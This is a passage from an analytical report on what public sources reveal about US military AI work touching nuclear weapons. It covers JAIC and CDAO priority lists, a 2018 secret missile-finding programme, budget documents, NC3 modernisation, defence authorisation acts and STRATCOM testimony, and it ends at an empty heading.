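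Shanahan's refusal, unlike the report about modernisation, is a view of what the United States should do. One reason Shanahan gave was the "immaturity of technology today", which might stop applying as the technology improves. The refusal also concerned nuclear command, so it is weak evidence about warhead design or intelligence. Shanahan had led Project Maven before running the JAIC, and clearly did not object to AI that helps find targets.

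The report about modernisation is more useful because it is a factual claim about what an organisation was doing. It is in the reporter's words rather than Shanahan's, but a director speaking on the subject that day would probably have corrected a mistake. But it covers only one office in one year. Other parts of the Pentagon were running the modernisation and didn't need the JAIC's help to buy software that used machine learning.

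The first list was mild because, according to the speech, the JAIC had deliberately started with low-risk projects that could not kill anyone, such as wildfire mapping. It planned to move on to combat-related work, such as intelligence analysis and targeting, in 2020, so the first list did not show the full extent of its ambitions.

### The turn to warfighting

In September 2020, Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, announced that the JAIC would focus more on joint warfighting, meaning combat operations that involve more than one service. It would begin with "decision support tools for front-line commanders", including an "operations cognitive assistant" that used predictive analytics to speed up decisions. *Delivering AI to Warfighters Is Strategic Imperative* (Vergun, 2020) reports that the JAIC's budget had grown from $89 million in fiscal year 2019 to $268 million in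 2020, and that the Pentagon planned to spend about $1.6 billion over the next few years.

Decision support is one of the most sensitive uses of AI in a nuclear crisis, but Deasy's wording points to conventional war, since the president, not front-line commanders, decides on nuclear use. Readers could also mistake two other details in the speech for nuclear connections. Deasy named the Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, among the JAIC's partners, but the department also runs many civilian laboratories, and Deasy mentioned it alongside the European Union and universities. The JAIC had also built software for US Northern Command, whose commander heads NORAD, but that software helped the National Guard deal with panic buying.

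*What is the Missions Directorate?* describes the five mission initiatives the JAIC had by March 2021: Business Process Transformation, Joint Information Warfare, Joint Warfighting, Joint Force Protection and Joint Logistics. Two of the descriptions contain words that could have a nuclear meaning.

Joint Force Protection covered "Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction", along with disaster relief and the protection of troops. This is the only phrase in any of the lists that necessarily includes nuclear weapons, but the Pentagon uses it for efforts to stop hostile states and terrorists from acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to deal with the effects if they do. AI might help here by searching for smuggled material or predicting where a chemical cloud will drift. Neither has much to do with American nuclear forces. A program that located North Korean missile launchers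 would be harder to classify, because it could count as countering weapons of mass destruction and also influence a decision about nuclear use.

Joint Warfighting included "AI in command and control, fires, and maneuver and mobility", where "fires" means attacks with artillery, missiles and similar weapons. The Pentagon uses "command and control" for directing forces of every kind, but officials usually add "nuclear" when they mean nuclear forces. The rest of the phrase also suggests a conventional battlefield. The JAIC could still have affected nuclear command indirectly, through the communications systems that nuclear and conventional forces share.

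The list also had only five headings, while the inventory of AI projects that the JAIC delivered a month later included hundreds, even without classified work. The headings could describe the JAIC's own priorities but not what the rest of the Pentagon was doing.

### From the JAIC to the CDAO

In 2022 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) absorbed the JAIC. The new office had a broader job that included managing the Pentagon's data and Advana, a data platform that began as a tool for the Pentagon's comptroller. This broader job makes the later lists difficult to compare with the earlier ones. When "Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction" is missing from a later list, the work may have ended, moved elsewhere, or become too routine to mention.

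In July 2025 the CDAO announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for advanced AI models. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Goes to War* that the Pentagon, citing national security, released very little else about the awards.

The CDAO had reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, but in August 2025 the Pentagon moved it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warned that the move would signal to the military that AI was not ready for serious use. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy head, disagreed in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying it had made AI more prominent and let the office work faster.

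### The seven projects of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now calls the Department of War, signed a six-page AI strategy. It is the Pentagon's third AI strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The strategy lists seven "Pace-Setting Projects" under three headings (Department of War, 2026).

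*Warfighting*

- Swarm Forge brings military units and technology companies together to find "novel ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled capabilities".
- Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it.
- Ender's Foundry improves simulations, so that US forces "stay ahead of AI-enabled adversaries".

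*Intelligence*

- Open Arsenal uses technical intelligence to develop new capabilities, "turning intel into weapons in hours not years".
- Project Grant is meant to move deterrence away from "static postures and speculation" and towards "dynamic pressure with interpretable results".

*Enterprise*

- GenAI.mil gives three million civilian and military staff access to "America's world-leading AI models".
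- Enterprise Agents is a guide to "rapid and secure AI agent development and deployment" for office work.

The word "nuclear" does not appear in the strategy, and neither do NC3, warheads or US Strategic Command (STRATCOM). "Deterrence" appears once, in the sentence on Project Grant. A search for nuclear terms alone would miss some relevant instructions, though.

Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to accelerate "special initiatives outlined in classified annexes", one of which accompanied the strategy as a separate document. The public list of priorities therefore leaves out at least some classified work, and we don't know whether anything left out concerns nuclear weapons.

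Hegseth also gave every combatant command 30 days to choose at least three projects to follow closely behind the seven. The public text doesn't exempt STRATCOM, the combatant command responsible for US nuclear forces. Unless a classified document exempted it, STRATCOM should have chosen at least three AI projects by 8 February 2026. These may be administrative projects unrelated to launch decisions, but the order makes it unlikely that STRATCOM had no AI priorities.

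A third instruction concerns testing. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the processes that slow down AI and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy makes no exception for the certification of NC3 systems, though this doesn't mean that the board has waived any nuclear requirement or would want to. Attitudes have clearly changed since 2019, when Shanahan wanted "a lot of time to test and evaluate" before anyone considered AI for nuclear command. Hegseth wrote of military AI in general that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

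### Project Grant

The sentence on Project Grant is vague. "Static postures" probably refers to where the United States stations its forces and how ready they are. "Dynamic pressure with interpretable results" could mean changing those arrangements often and measuring how an adversary reacts. Defense One read it similarly, as a project to make posture planning more "dynamic". On this reading, a model might predict how China would respond if an aircraft carrier moved closer to its coast, and analysts would then compare the prediction with what happened. That would explain why the project is under intelligence, since observing an adversary's response is intelligence work.

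This could involve nuclear weapons, though it doesn't have to. The United States also pressures its adversaries by flying nuclear-capable bombers and sending missile submarines to foreign ports, and a model that recommended such moves would be close to nuclear planning.

An office's use of the word "deterrence" doesn't show whether it works on nuclear weapons. Specialists on nuclear strategy often use the word to mean nuclear deterrence, but the Pentagon uses it for almost everything. The CDAO describes "Advancing deterrence" as half of its mission and says it does this by giving troops "the best digital capabilities". In 2021 the JAIC listed deterring adversaries as the objective of Joint Warfighting.

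Officials have added almost nothing to their one-sentence description of Project Grant since January. The Department of War's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, repeats the sentence, as does the CDAO's website. When Mapes discussed the projects in May, the description of Project Grant was almost word for word the same.

The CDAO has been more open about other projects. In June it selected 25 companies, including Anduril and AeroVironment, for a Swarm Forge event (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). The same month it publicly launched Agent Network. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes the project as covering battle management, decision support and targeting.

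The contrast seems to be poor evidence that Project Grant is nuclear. Swarm Forge depends on companies competing to take part, so the CDAO has to advertise it. Project Grant may not need such competition, and a project that uses intelligence about foreign forces would be kept secret whether those forces were nuclear or conventional. Open Arsenal, the other intelligence project, is a fairer comparison. Mapes's account of it was also very brief, which suggests that the secrecy goes with intelligence work in general.

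All seven projects were due to give a first demonstration to users by 9 July 2026. Their leaders report progress each month to the deputy secretary and to Michael, not to the public, so the lack of news about Project Grant does not show that it is late.

### How much silence is worth

Simple arithmetic with illustrative numbers can show how much evidence a missing entry provides. Suppose that before seeing any list, someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the CDAO does secret nuclear work. Suppose also that if it does, it would leave the work off a public list 90% of the time. If it does no such work, the list will certainly not mention any.

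Now imagine 200 offices like this one. A hundred do secret nuclear work, and 90 of those publish lists that leave it out. The other hundred do none, and all of their lists are silent too. That makes 190 silent lists, of which 90 come from offices with secret nuclear work, or about 47%. The same calculation as a formula is:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

So reading the list should lower the estimate only slightly, from 50% to about 47%. Finding nothing would lower it much more if, for example, an inspector with access to every classified programme had examined all of the office's contracts. If such a search missed nuclear work only 5% of the time, it would find nothing in 5 of the hundred offices that do it and in all of the hundred that don't. Finding nothing would then lower the probability to 5 in 105, or about 5%.

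Adding more lists doesn't help much. If a rule kept secret work off the first of the three full lists, from 2019, 2021 and 2026, it would keep it off the others too, and the three together would provide no more evidence than one. If each list were instead an independent chance for secret work to be disclosed, its absence from all three would lower the probability that it exists to about 42%.

A denial is stronger evidence than silence, because an official who wants to hide something can usually decline to comment instead of lying. Suppose that officials would falsely deny nuclear work one time in five, and would always deny it if there was none. A denial would then lower the probability of nuclear work from 50% to about 17%. The 2019 report that the JAIC had no part in NC3 modernisation is therefore more informative than any of the lists, although it applies only to that office, that task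 and that time.

Silence is evidence against one possibility. The table gives each of four possibilities a starting probability of 25% and treats them as if only one could be true.

| | Before | Chance of a silent list | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the government does nuclear AI work | 25% | 100% | 33% |
| Other offices do it | 25% | 100% | 33% |
| The CDAO does it in secret | 25% | 90% | 30% |
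| The CDAO does it openly, as a priority | 25% | 10% | 3% |

Given these lists, nuclear weapons are very unlikely to be an open priority of the CDAO. The other three possibilities remain almost equally likely, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

### No work, another office, or secret work

The strongest evidence that there is little nuclear AI work comes from people who follow the Pentagon closely. Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, which fits the CDAO's list. But they also wrote that progress had not stopped, and their example of NC3 cybersecurity shows that some nuclear AI work exists. Klare goes much further, writing that AI "is being integrated into every aspect of NC3". That is a lot to conclude from unclassified sources, and Scharre and Depp's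 more limited claim seems easier to defend.

Senior officials have at least considered nuclear uses for commercial AI. During a contract dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would oppose the use of its model Claude in nuclear operations. According to Klare, Amodei reportedly said no. Michael's example was shooting down enemy missiles in a nuclear war. His question doesn't show that such a programme exists, and he may have chosen an extreme case to win an argument, but the CDAO reports to him.

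There is better evidence that other offices do the work, because some of it is public. NORAD's Pathfinder, for example, appears on none of the lists. The weapons laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, so their AI projects would not be on a Pentagon list. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked companies in September 2026 for AI that could identify missile threats. The request seems to have come from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, not from the CDAO. Missile defence covers many missiles that carry no nuclear warhead, so it is nuclear-adjacent at most.

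Shanahan has since argued that governments should look for nuclear risks in these places, because a review limited to NC3 would miss systems that seem unrelated, such as the computer vision models in Project Maven.

However, divisions between offices are now less likely to explain why a priority list leaves something out. Michael told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that the CDAO, the Defense Innovation Unit, the research agency DARPA and the Strategic Capabilities Office were now all under one leadership, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). In 2019 the head of the JAIC might not have known what another office was building. Michael oversees several of the offices he named, so if the CDAO's list leaves out their nuclear-adjacent work, it is unlikely to be because he doesn't know about it. The armed services,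 STRATCOM and the Energy Department are still separate from this group.

The Pentagon certainly has secret AI projects. The 2026 strategy has a classified annex, and at the May hearing Senator Elissa Slotkin mentioned a recent classified briefing on the "classified AI race", particularly with China. Michael said that the Pentagon had signed agreements with nearly all the leading AI companies to put their models on classified networks. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, counts at least about $75 billion for military AI since 2016, excluding secret programmes. All of this would be true whether or not any of the secret work was nuclear, so it shows that nuclear work could be hidden but is only weak evidence that such work exists.

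Work can be both secret and run by another office. The programme to find missiles that journalists uncovered in 2018 was already under way when the Pentagon created the JAIC, and neither the JAIC nor the CDAO ever listed it.

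## The secret missile-finding programme reported in 2018

On 5 June 2018 Reuters reported that the US military was increasing its spending on secret research into AI that could find nuclear-capable missiles before they were launched. *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program* (Stewart, 2018) described several classified programmes. Their software was meant to search satellite images and other data for signs that a country was preparing a launch, and to track mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry and fire missiles.

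Stewart relied on budget documents and more than half a dozen sources, including US officials who stayed anonymous because the research was classified. According to several officials and the documents, the Trump administration wanted $83 million for one of the programmes in fiscal year 2019, more than three times the previous year's amount. A plan to extend the work on mobile launchers to more adversaries also appeared in the documents. But only one person told Stewart about a pilot project on North Korea, and only one official said that the military was already testing an early prototype of a system to track launchers.

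Nobody Stewart quoted by name directly confirmed any of this. Robert Work, who had stepped down as deputy defense secretary the year before, said AI could "find the needle in the haystack" but did not mention particular projects. Mac Thornberry, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, came closest when he said that Russia and China were pursuing "these sorts of things", probably with greater effort in some ways "than we have".

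The anonymous sources may also have had something to gain from the story. Some officials thought the Pentagon spent far too little on military AI, and others feared that the missile research was too limited. A report about promising work on a small budget could help them get more money. This possible motive calls for caution about how well the prototype worked, but it gives little reason to doubt that the programme existed.

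The sum was small for the Pentagon but large for military AI at the time. The JAIC's whole budget for the same fiscal year was $89 million.

Officials told Stewart that military and private researchers around Washington were building on technology from companies financed by In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' venture capital fund. They said the researchers used the agencies' commercial cloud service to look for patterns and anomalies in the data, some of which came from radar that can penetrate storms and foliage. Such radar would be useful against North Korea, which can hide its mobile missiles in forests as well as in tunnels and caves.

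### Looking for the budget line

According to Chavez's write-up of an interview for the radio programme *Texas Standard*, Stewart later said the secret programme had left a public trace because the Pentagon must give Congress some details of a project when it asks for the money. In his article, Stewart wrote that "near impenetrable jargon" in the latest budget hid the few details that were public.

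According to the documents, the Pentagon planned to extend the launcher project to "the remainder" of its "4+1 problem sets". "4+1" was its shorthand for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups. Readers who knew this could infer from "the remainder" that the project had started with at least one of the five, but they could not tell which. Stewart's source said it was North Korea. The phrase may not be a carefully chosen list of targets, though, since terrorist groups have no nuclear missiles to find and Iran had no nuclear weapons in 2018.

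Stewart did not say which budget line he had read, and it does not appear in the public documents most likely to contain it. The right line should show about $83 million for fiscal 2019 and less than $28 million for fiscal 2018. It might also mention using algorithms against the "rogue mobile missile threat", a phrase Stewart attributed to one project in the interview. He may actually have said "road-mobile", the term the Pentagon uses in its budget documents.

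The closest match by subject is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Missile Defeat Project* (2017), a budget justification published a year before the Reuters story. It states that the project "counters the growing global advancement and proliferation of road-mobile ballistic missile threats". Its plans for 2017 included $7.2 million for a "Find and Mark Experiment for Mobile Missiles" and $22 million for a demonstration satellite to locate targets. But the text never mentions AI or machine learning, and the sums don't match those Reuters reported.

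Several entries in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Advanced Innovative Technologies* (2018) are closer in method to the reported programme. This was the fiscal 2019 budget of the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new military uses of existing technology. Two of its projects, Hoover and Carnac, have almost the same description. Each "applies machine learning algorithms and techniques to existing sensors", and neither entry names a target.

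| Budget entry | 2018, $ million | 2019, $ million | Mentions mobile missiles | Mentions AI or machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programme Reuters described | under 28 | 83 | yes | unknown |
| Missile Defeat Project | 98.4 | 0 (planned) | yes | no |
| Hoover | 46.0 | 74.5 | no | yes |
| Carnac | 0 | 22.1 | no | yes |
| Third Eye (real-time tracking and targeting) | 35.4 | 25.2 | no | no |
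| Vanguard (detecting movement on a battlefield) | 8.5 | 9.4 | no | no |

None of these fits. The line may be in the budget of one of the armed services. Some of the related money may also be outside the public budget, because the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2019 Budget Estimates* (2018) refers readers to separate intelligence budget books for the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the agency that analyses satellite images. The Missile Defeat Project had earlier received funding from "a few classified program elements".

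### What the budget alone would have shown

Without the officials, a careful reader of the line Stewart found could have learned that the Pentagon was spending more on something to do with mobile missiles and meant to apply it to several adversaries. They probably would not have learned that a working prototype existed or that it focused first on North Korea.

Even a fairly long entry, such as the one for Hoover, can convey little. The Pentagon planned to write an operational security plan in 2018 and conduct "initial flight testing" in 2019, so the sensor presumably flies. The stated purpose is to reduce operators' workload and the amount of data the system has to move, which would suit an aircraft looking for ships or radars just as well as one looking for missile launchers. For more detail, the entry refers readers to documents "at a higher classification".

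The aim of finding mobile launchers was public. *Sensor Technology*, another fiscal 2019 budget document, lists them among the targets that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to detect, and gives "countering camouflage, concealment, and deception" as one of its needs. Budget entries of this period could name the target or the method. Stewart connected the two, and added the country and the stage the work had reached.

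### The contrast with Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon launched and publicised Project Maven, its AI programme for drone video. Like the missile programmes, Maven used software to search more imagery than analysts could look at, and it drew on commercial technology. Yet the Pentagon kept the missile programmes secret, probably because launcher crews could have adapted if they had known about them.

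Publicity about Maven did not make its budget much easier to understand. The Strategic Capabilities Office had an entry called MAVEN, with $16 million for 2018 and $13.9 million for 2019, presumably for its share of the project. The description reads: "Leverage advanced commercial technologies to provide advantage to the warfighter in contested environments." The entry mentions data sets and algorithms but not drones, video or AI, and some details are again reserved for classified documents. Readers could recognise this entry, unlike Hoover's, only because the Pentagon had already explained the name Maven elsewhere.

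Maven later got its own budget line under its formal name. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)* (2019) mentions the "rapid expansion of AI to other mission areas besides GEOINT". GEOINT is geospatial intelligence, the analysis of images and maps. The other areas could have included finding missile launchers, but the wording doesn't show that they did.

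### Why finding launchers matters to nuclear deterrence

Reuters did not report that the missile-finding software was part of nuclear command and control. The software used intelligence data, and its output could have supported diplomacy, missile defence or a conventional attack. But if it worked, it would threaten another country's second-strike capability, because a mobile launcher's main protection is that the enemy doesn't know where it is.

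That protection grows with the time since the launcher was last seen. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour. An hour later, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of that spot. If one nuclear warhead destroys every launcher within 5 kilometres, covering the whole circle takes roughly (30/5)², or 36 warheads. After only ten minutes, the launcher is at most 5 kilometres away and one warhead is enough. (These numbers are invented, and real launchers cannot drive in every direction.) The delay includes the time an analyst needs to find the launcher in the photograph, and AI could shorten this part most.

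Conventional weapons destroy a much smaller area than nuclear weapons, so an attacker using them needs an almost current position for the target. The Missile Defeat Project listed "responsive conventional counterforce", which means attacking an enemy's weapons with non-nuclear arms, among its five areas of work. With good enough tracking, the United States could endanger a rival's nuclear missiles without using nuclear weapons.

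Finding most of the launchers may still not be enough. Suppose a country has 20 and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Few leaders would attack a nuclear-armed country if there were an 88% chance that at least one missile would survive. But with AI, the outcomes may not be independent. If one model searches for every launcher, camouflage that hides one launcher from it will probably hide the others too, and a method that finds one may find them all. In the extreme case, where the model finds either all the launchers or none, the chance of destroying all 20 rises to 90%, although the average number of survivors is still two.

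The country being watched does not know these figures, so it might build more launchers, move them more often, or plan to fire early in a crisis to avoid losing them. Planning to fire early is the most dangerous response, and a country might do it because of a system that doesn't work. The effect would be largest for North Korea, which depends heavily on mobile missiles. Russia and China also have missile submarines and silos, so losing their mobile launchers would not disarm them, but the "4+1" plan gave both a reason to take the programme seriously.

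According to one official, the programme's purpose was to find a missile "before they launch it" and make it harder to get off the ground. Supporters could reasonably argue that earlier warning also gives diplomats more time. However, a rival has no way to tell whether the United States intends to use the data for diplomacy or an attack, because the same data would serve both.

Experts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and elsewhere told Stewart that China and Russia would very probably try to deceive the software. As an example of how this might work, Stewart cited an experiment in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle that an advanced Google image classifier mistook for a rifle. The experiment suggests that such deception is possible, but the students could study the classifier they were trying to fool, which a foreign missile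 unit normally could not. Steven Walker, then director of DARPA, said that people still had to review what AI systems concluded, "because these systems can be fooled".

### Hyten's warning

General John Hyten, then the head of STRATCOM, told Stewart that once such systems were fully operational, the Pentagon would need safeguards to ensure that humans controlled the pace of nuclear decisions. He referred to the "escalation ladder", the series of steps by which a confrontation becomes more serious. AI "could force you onto that ladder if you don't put the safeguards in", he said, and "once you're on it, then everything starts moving."

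An alert about a possible launch could have this effect even if no computer had authority to fire anything. Suppose the software reports that North Korea is preparing a missile. American commanders might have an hour to destroy it on the ground, so they move aircraft into position. North Korea sees the aircraft and disperses its other launchers, and the software reports those movements as further preparations. Humans make every decision in this sequence, but the first alert determines when they have to make them.

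Even a correct alert could mislead, because North Korea often launches missiles as tests, and preparations for a test can look much like preparations for an attack. An image model may detect a launcher being fuelled but not what its crew has been ordered to do. False alarms would add to the problem. A system that raised a false alarm on one day in a hundred would do so three or four times a year.

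In the interview Chavez wrote up, Stewart said that an AI warning should not automatically put US missile forces on alert, and that a person should first confirm the warning was real. That would stop some false alarms, but it is a weaker safeguard than Hyten's, because a person can confirm a warning and still have too little time to think. Hyten spoke of safeguards that the Pentagon would have to design later, so his remarks show that the commander of US nuclear forces took the risk seriously in 2018, but not that any particular protection existed.

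### The record after 2018

Public information about the programme itself appears to end with Stewart's reporting. In July 2018 a Defense Department information centre reposted the opening of the Reuters story on its website but filed the article as external, non-government material, so the repost was not official confirmation.

Some officials had expected parts of the system to become viable in the early 2020s. It is unknown whether that happened, whether the Pentagon received the $83 million, or whether it extended the work from North Korea to Russia and China. In September 2026 the Pentagon requested AI to identify missile threats, which suggests that it still wants this kind of tool, but no public information connects that request to the programme reported in 2018.

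## AI in the modernisation of US nuclear command and control

The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) equipment, some of which is decades old. Until 2019 the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a network that carries orders to its nuclear forces. Machines of that age can't run a modern machine-learning model, so if the United States adds such models to its warning and command chain, it will probably do so with the new equipment.

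### What the Pentagon is replacing

No single programme covers the modernisation of US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The NC3 network includes more than 200 "programs of record", meaning programmes with their own approved place in the budget, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). The armed services buy the equipment, but since 2018 the commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) has had overall responsibility for NC3, including what the new systems must do and how they fit together.

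The table shows four of the largest replacements, with the contract values that the government announced.

| Current system | Its job | Replacement | Main contractor | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-4B aircraft | Flying command post for national leaders | Survivable Airborne Operations Center | Sierra Nevada | $13 billion (2024) |
| E-6B aircraft | Relaying orders to missile submarines | E-130J | Northrop Grumman | $3.5 billion (2024) |
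| Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites | Carrying orders during a nuclear war | Evolved Strategic Satellite Communications | Boeing | $2.8 billion (2025) |
| Space-Based Infrared System | Detecting missile launches | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared | Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman | Several since 2018 |

In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected that modernising command, control, communications and early-warning systems would cost $79 billion from 2025 to 2034, about 8 per cent of the $946 billion it projected for all US nuclear forces. The average of about $8 billion a year is less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026) puts at $1.1 trillion.

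None of the four purchases is an AI programme, but each aircraft or satellite needs data links, ground equipment and software, any of which could include a learned model.

### The defence authorisation acts

Legislation is the most authoritative public evidence on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but outsiders can learn little from it about what exists. The main statute is Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025 (FY2025 NDAA), which has two short subsections and became law in December 2024.

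The first subsection is a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force. It says AI could help secure strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient, and model how weapons function. It adds that the military must take particular care not to make its most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

The second is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named three areas where it might: the functioning of weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The last phrase applies only to the people who carry out a president's decision, such as the crew members who must act together to launch a missile. A program that assembled the president's options and recommended one would not conflict with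 it.

Of the four questions about a programme, Section 1638 therefore addresses only what authority the software has. Even on that question, Congress wrote "should" and did not define AI, set a deadline, require a report or impose a penalty.

The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the provision, presents it as stronger than that. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls the provision the first US policy on AI in NC3 and credits it with keeping final authorisation "firmly under human control". "First" is fair only for statutes, because the Pentagon had already made a pledge about human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Encode also writes that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. Congress did describe both uses as promising, but the Pentagon probably didn't need congressional permission for them.

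The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, signed by President Trump on 18 December 2025, may add nothing specific on AI in NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* covers the act's main nuclear provisions and mentions none on AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the act's subtitle on AI is in the part on cyberspace. A rule on AI in NC3 could be there or among the nuclear provisions, so its absence from an overview of the nuclear provisions is only weak evidence that the act contains no such rule.

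The same act shows how much detail Congress can demand. The Air Force must now report on the B-21 bomber with a table of planned and actual milestones in six-month steps, including performance goals and whether they were met. A similar requirement for AI in NC3 would let at least those members of Congress with access to the report see how well the systems work.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a firmer rule than section 1638. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 act would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft would still allow the military to use AI to select nuclear targets and draft strike options, as long as a person decided to launch. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on AI target selection in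 a separate bill eight days before the committee finished its draft, but the committee left it out.

Unusually, the draft also covers performance. It would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in military AI, and have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. It is also unclear how much of the draft would apply to NC3, since the senators were mainly concerned with autonomous weapons.

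The House passed its version of the act in July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had agreed on. A committee's wording can change or disappear in negotiations, so the June draft is evidence of what the committee wanted, not of the final law. A proposed ban also does not show that anyone was planning what it forbids. Four members of Congress from both parties had sought a similar ban in 2023, before most of the official statements about AI at STRATCOM.

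### Solicitations and budgets

A request to industry is better evidence that the military wants a particular tool, because an office has to describe the job to get useful bids. The clearest recent example in the nuclear enterprise is the Air Force's search for a single AI interface to Minuteman III maintenance data. According to TechRadar, the missile could stay in service until it is 66 or even 80 years old, so spotting worn parts is clearly valuable.

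The request makes clear what the AI would be used for, but it shows only that a need exists, not that a working system does. It also shows how the phrase "AI in nuclear command and control" can mislead. The US definition that Shanahan uses counts maintaining nuclear forces as part of nuclear command and control. It would therefore be accurate to say that the Air Force is seeking AI for nuclear command and control, but most listeners would imagine something much more alarming than a search tool for repair records.

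The Pentagon's September 2026 request for AI to identify missile threats is closer to the warning chain. Peck describes the aim as cutting through "the confusion of missile defense". Missile warning software has a similar task, because it also has to tell real threats from everything else the sensors pick up. A tool that works for missile defence could later be used for warning, but the request is not evidence that anyone has decided to do this.

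Budgets are of limited help in tracking AI, even in a $79 billion effort. If AI accounted for 1 per cent of the total (an invented figure), it would receive $790 million over ten years, or $79 million a year. That is close to the $83 million that the Trump administration reportedly wanted in fiscal 2019 for a single secret missile-finding programme. But if the NC3 money were divided evenly among 200 programmes, each would have only about $400,000 a year for AI. An amount that small could easily go unnoticed in a satellite contract's line for ground software, without anybody trying to hide it.

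### Testimony and speeches from STRATCOM

The most quoted official statement on the subject comes from General Anthony Cotton, who commanded STRATCOM until late 2025. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 26 March 2025, he said that "USSTRATCOM will use AI/ML [machine learning] to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

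This is strong evidence of intent, because the commander responsible for US nuclear forces gave it to Congress in prepared testimony. It is much weaker evidence about NC3. The testimony, *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (Cotton, 2025), begins by listing STRATCOM's responsibilities, which include global strike, missile threat assessment and operations in the electromagnetic spectrum as well as NC3. Software that helped staff decide which radio frequencies to jam would therefore fit the sentence. The promise about human authority is also general. It rules out a machine that makes the final decision, but not one whose advice a commander has no time to question.

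Cotton had been more specific in 2024, saying in remarks published by U.S. Strategic Command that "we are also developing" AI-enabled, "human-led decision support tools" to help leaders respond to "complex, time-sensitive scenarios". The present tense indicates that work had started.

The passage leaves unclear whether these tools are part of NC3. Cotton mentioned them just after describing upgrades to old NC3 systems, secure cloud computing and protection against electromagnetic pulses. The word "also" could introduce another part of the same modernisation or a separate project. Breaking Defense (2024) took the first view, reporting Cotton as saying that STRATCOM must update its NC3 systems and that this "includes implementing artificial intelligence and machine learning". That wording is the reporter's, and the article's direct quotations are about resilience and about AI's value for deterrence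 in general.

*New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025) quotes Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, on turning "data advantage" into "decision advantage" and then "warfighting advantage". Decision advantage usually means making good decisions faster than an opponent can. In 2018 General Hyten described AI's speed mainly as a danger, because it could push commanders up the escalation ladder. Cotton and Correll present speed mostly as a benefit, although Cotton also stressed that a human must decide.

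In August 2026 Correll opened STRATCOM's annual Deterrence Symposium in Omaha. According to Salem (2026), in *STRATCOM*, Correll said the Pentagon was replacing all three legs of the nuclear triad (land-based missiles, submarines and bombers), modernising NC3, fielding advanced conventional weapons, and "integrating artificial intelligence and autonomous systems". Salem's account lists AI and NC3 as separate items. The speech therefore confirms that the Pentagon is integrating AI, but not whether it is doing so in NC3, in the other programmes listed or elsewhere.

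### Findings from think tanks

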